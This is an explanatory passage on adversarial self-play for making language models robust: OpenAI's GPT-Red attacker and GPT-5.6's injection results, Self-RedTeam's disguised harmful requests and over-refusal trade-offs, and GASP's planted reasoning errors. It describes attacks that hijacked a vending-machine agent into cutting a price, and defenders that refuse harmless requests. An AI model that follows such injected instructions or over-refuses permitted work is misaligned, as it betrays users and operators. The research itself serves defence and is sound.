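In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as KataGo's adversaries had. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against several defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack beat them all, so the attacker did better by probing each defender for weaknesses.

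In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then took the attacks it had found against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. Some failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to individual defenders. The experiment used many defenders to train a more versatile attacker. Czempin and Gleave had done the reverse in Laser Tag, using many attackers to train a more robust defender.

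In a smaller experiment, OpenAI also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. It trained defenders against a fixed attacker that only followed a prompt, a fixed attacker that could also refine its attacks through queries, and an attacker trained in self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. But the test may have favoured this defender, because most of OpenAI's benchmarks for direct injections consist of attacks collected from its own attacker runs.

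Checkpoints from the same kind of run showed little sign of cycling. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence had shown similar progress, although the final network was still exploitable.

### How GPT-5.6 withstood the attacks

GPT-Red's main purpose was to make OpenAI's released models more robust. The researchers mixed attacks from GPT-Red into the training of GPT-5.6, as they had done with weaker attackers for each model since GPT-5.2. Across successive models, the process resembles the alternating rounds in Go more than continuous self-play. An attacker trains against past models, the next model trains on its attacks, and the cycle repeats.

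The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and tasks held out of training | The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, plus unseen datasets and an unseen domain, agentic coding | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% in the best case |
| Scenarios from a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, with queries to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
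| Attacks from the same competition | People | None succeeded, after the researchers corrected one grading error |
| One especially hard class of direct injection | A specialised attacker | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, and GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |

The first row is a demanding test because GPT-5.6 trained only on the weaker half of the attacks. Its results are also the least reassuring, since a large share of the strong attacks still worked on some held-out sets. The last row does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and OpenAI reports no control model trained like GPT-5.6 but without GPT-Red's attacks.

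The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, and a real attacker may try many times. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about a 56% chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one attack in a given scenario is likely to resist similar ones. OpenAI's researchers add that the test overstates the danger from real attackers, because it leaves out the protections a finished product puts around the model.

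*GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI measured over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) but gives no figures, so the results don't show how much the defence reduced the model's ordinary usefulness, if at all.

### Whether anyone trained a new attacker against GPT-5.6

OpenAI ran the training and the tests, and does not report any attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks within an attempt, but its weights came from training against earlier defenders.

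This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, which is what OpenAI did with the human ones. GPT-Red had learned to adapt to different defenders, and its skills also carried over to unfamiliar systems. In one trial, it attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

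However, an attacker that fails when it can only query a new defender may succeed after training against it. In Go, the original ring adversary could also query KataGo's defended network, but it began to win regularly only after further training against such networks.

OpenAI's researchers write that "robustness remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not. They plan to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. If the next GPT-Red trains against GPT-5.6, its success rate and the computation it needs would provide the missing test.

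### One small model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tried the same idea at a scale a university could afford, and measured any loss in ordinary performance. Its method, Self-RedTeam, used a single network as both attacker and defender, and each run took about two to four hours on four GPUs.

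The attacker rewrites a plain request. It tries to make a harmful request harder to recognise as harmful, and a harmless one look suspicious while staying harmless. The attacker and defender can each reason privately before writing. A separate classifier then decides whether the request and the reply were each harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker earns the negative of both. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything gets the first reward every time but averages zero on the second. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping the request's original intent, so that it can't win by turning harmless requests into harmful ones.

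Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game, where a harmful reply scores −1 and a refusal scores 0. They show that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. If some prompt produced a harmful reply, the attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

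The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model usually picks its words at random from a distribution. The argument then guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is not negative. If safe replies score 1 and a fraction $p$ of replies are harmful, the average is

$$(1-p)-p=1-2p,$$

so the defender could still give harmful replies up to half the time. "Harmful" also means whatever the classifier counts as harmful.

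The researchers state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. As evidence that training gets close, they point out that the defender's replies became almost 100% harmless during self-play, but that figure covers only the attacker the defender trained with.

### Gains and losses in Self-RedTeam

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models tested. The first column of figures is the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply, the second is the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered, and the third is how often a judge preferred its ordinary answers to those of a reference model. "Examples" means the model also trained on ordinary answers it had written earlier.

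| Training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Fixed requests | 51% | 98% | 23% |
| Fixed requests and examples | 51% | 99% | 36% |
| Self-play | 27% | 96% | 21% |
| Self-play and examples | 37% | 97% | 38% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 31% | 95% | 38% |

Self-play reduced harmful replies more than training on fixed requests did. Self-play alone also made ordinary answers much worse. Adding examples restored their quality but removed some of the protection.

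The advantage over training on fixed requests is hard to attribute to the learning attacker. The fixed requests seem to have been undisguised, so the defender trained on them may never have encountered a disguised attack in training. That defender also trained on fewer samples. A fairer comparison would use a large fixed collection of disguised attacks.

The side effects varied by model. Private reasoning was unnecessary for Qwen2.5-14B, but without it Llama 3.1 8B answered only 53% of disguised harmless requests. With reasoning and examples, Llama answered 94%, though the preference score for its ordinary answers fell from 25% to 21%. Qwen2.5-14B became worse at following detailed instructions, meeting all of them in 74% of prompts, down from 80%, although training on fixed requests with examples caused about the same loss. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

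When the reward comes from a classifier, the model may have learned only to satisfy that classifier. Liu and colleagues report that training with a different classifier worked at least as well on most measures, and that the improvements also appeared in tests with other judges. The gains are therefore unlikely to be specific to one classifier, but these results give little evidence of how the model would do against a new attacker.

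They came closest to testing this by running three existing automated attacks, which adjust to the target as they go. The most successful, X-Teaming, holds a conversation over several turns. Even after the defence, it succeeded on most goals against all three Qwen models, though its success rate fell from 88% to 62% against the smallest, from 88% to 80% against the middle one and from 76% to 66% against the largest. Each figure comes from 50 harmful goals, so the drop for the middle model amounts to four goals and could be chance.

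None of these attackers had trained against the finished Self-RedTeam models. The researchers could have filled this gap in the evaluation, because one of their comparisons already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed model. That attacker kept a high success rate, but 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, compared with 30% for the most common tactic in self-play. Such repetitive attacks make poor training data, but one successful tactic is enough to show that a defender is exploitable.

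### Corrupting and repairing a model's own reasoning

Self-play can do without a judge if a program can check the answers. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to mathematics, where the attack is an error planted in the model's own working. Models that reason well often fail to detect such an error and reach a wrong answer.

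The method, called GASP, starts from problems that the model already solves reliably. It cuts off a correct solution partway through. The model, acting as a "polluter", then rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution to include a plausible mistake. The same model, in its normal role, continues from the altered text. It earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the polluter earns the reverse. The two rewards always add to 1, so the game is strictly competitive, like Go.

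The difficulty is that the model almost never recovers at first. The learning rule compares a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

With $p=0.001$ and the 64 attempts per group that the researchers used, about 6% of groups would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the other 94%. GASP therefore shows the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and prompts it to write a short repair. It then trains the model to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone.

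The table shows how often two of the models correctly answered a set of school mathematics problems after GPT-5 had planted an error.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 10% | 7% |
| Self-play without repairs | 26% | 34% |
| Repairs, with a polluter that does not learn | 31% | 40% |
| Self-play with repairs written by GPT-5 | 36% | 46% |
| Repairs, with GPT-5 as the polluter | 74% | 83% |
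| Full GASP | 79% | 86% |

Neither self-play nor repairs helped much alone. With repairs, GPT-5 as a polluter that did not learn was almost as useful as a polluter that did. But GPT-5 also planted the errors in the test. Full GASP did slightly better without training against GPT-5, which is evidence that its protection carries over to at least one unfamiliar source of errors. On problems that the models already solved reliably, GASP raised these scores to 96% and 99%.

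Ordinary accuracy rose too, from 59% to 70% for the smaller model and from 85% to 94% for the larger. Li and colleagues attribute this to more cautious reasoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell slightly, and fell further when GPT-5 wrote the repairs. They suggest the larger drop occurred because imitating another model's style forces bigger changes to the network.

GPT-5 planted its errors by following a prompt and was not trained to beat the finished models. During GASP's training, the polluter learned against a frozen opponent for only five updates at a time before the roles switched. Freezing the finished model and training the polluter against it for thousands more updates would be a much harder test. It would also be easier to run than the equivalent for GPT-Red, because a program can check every answer.
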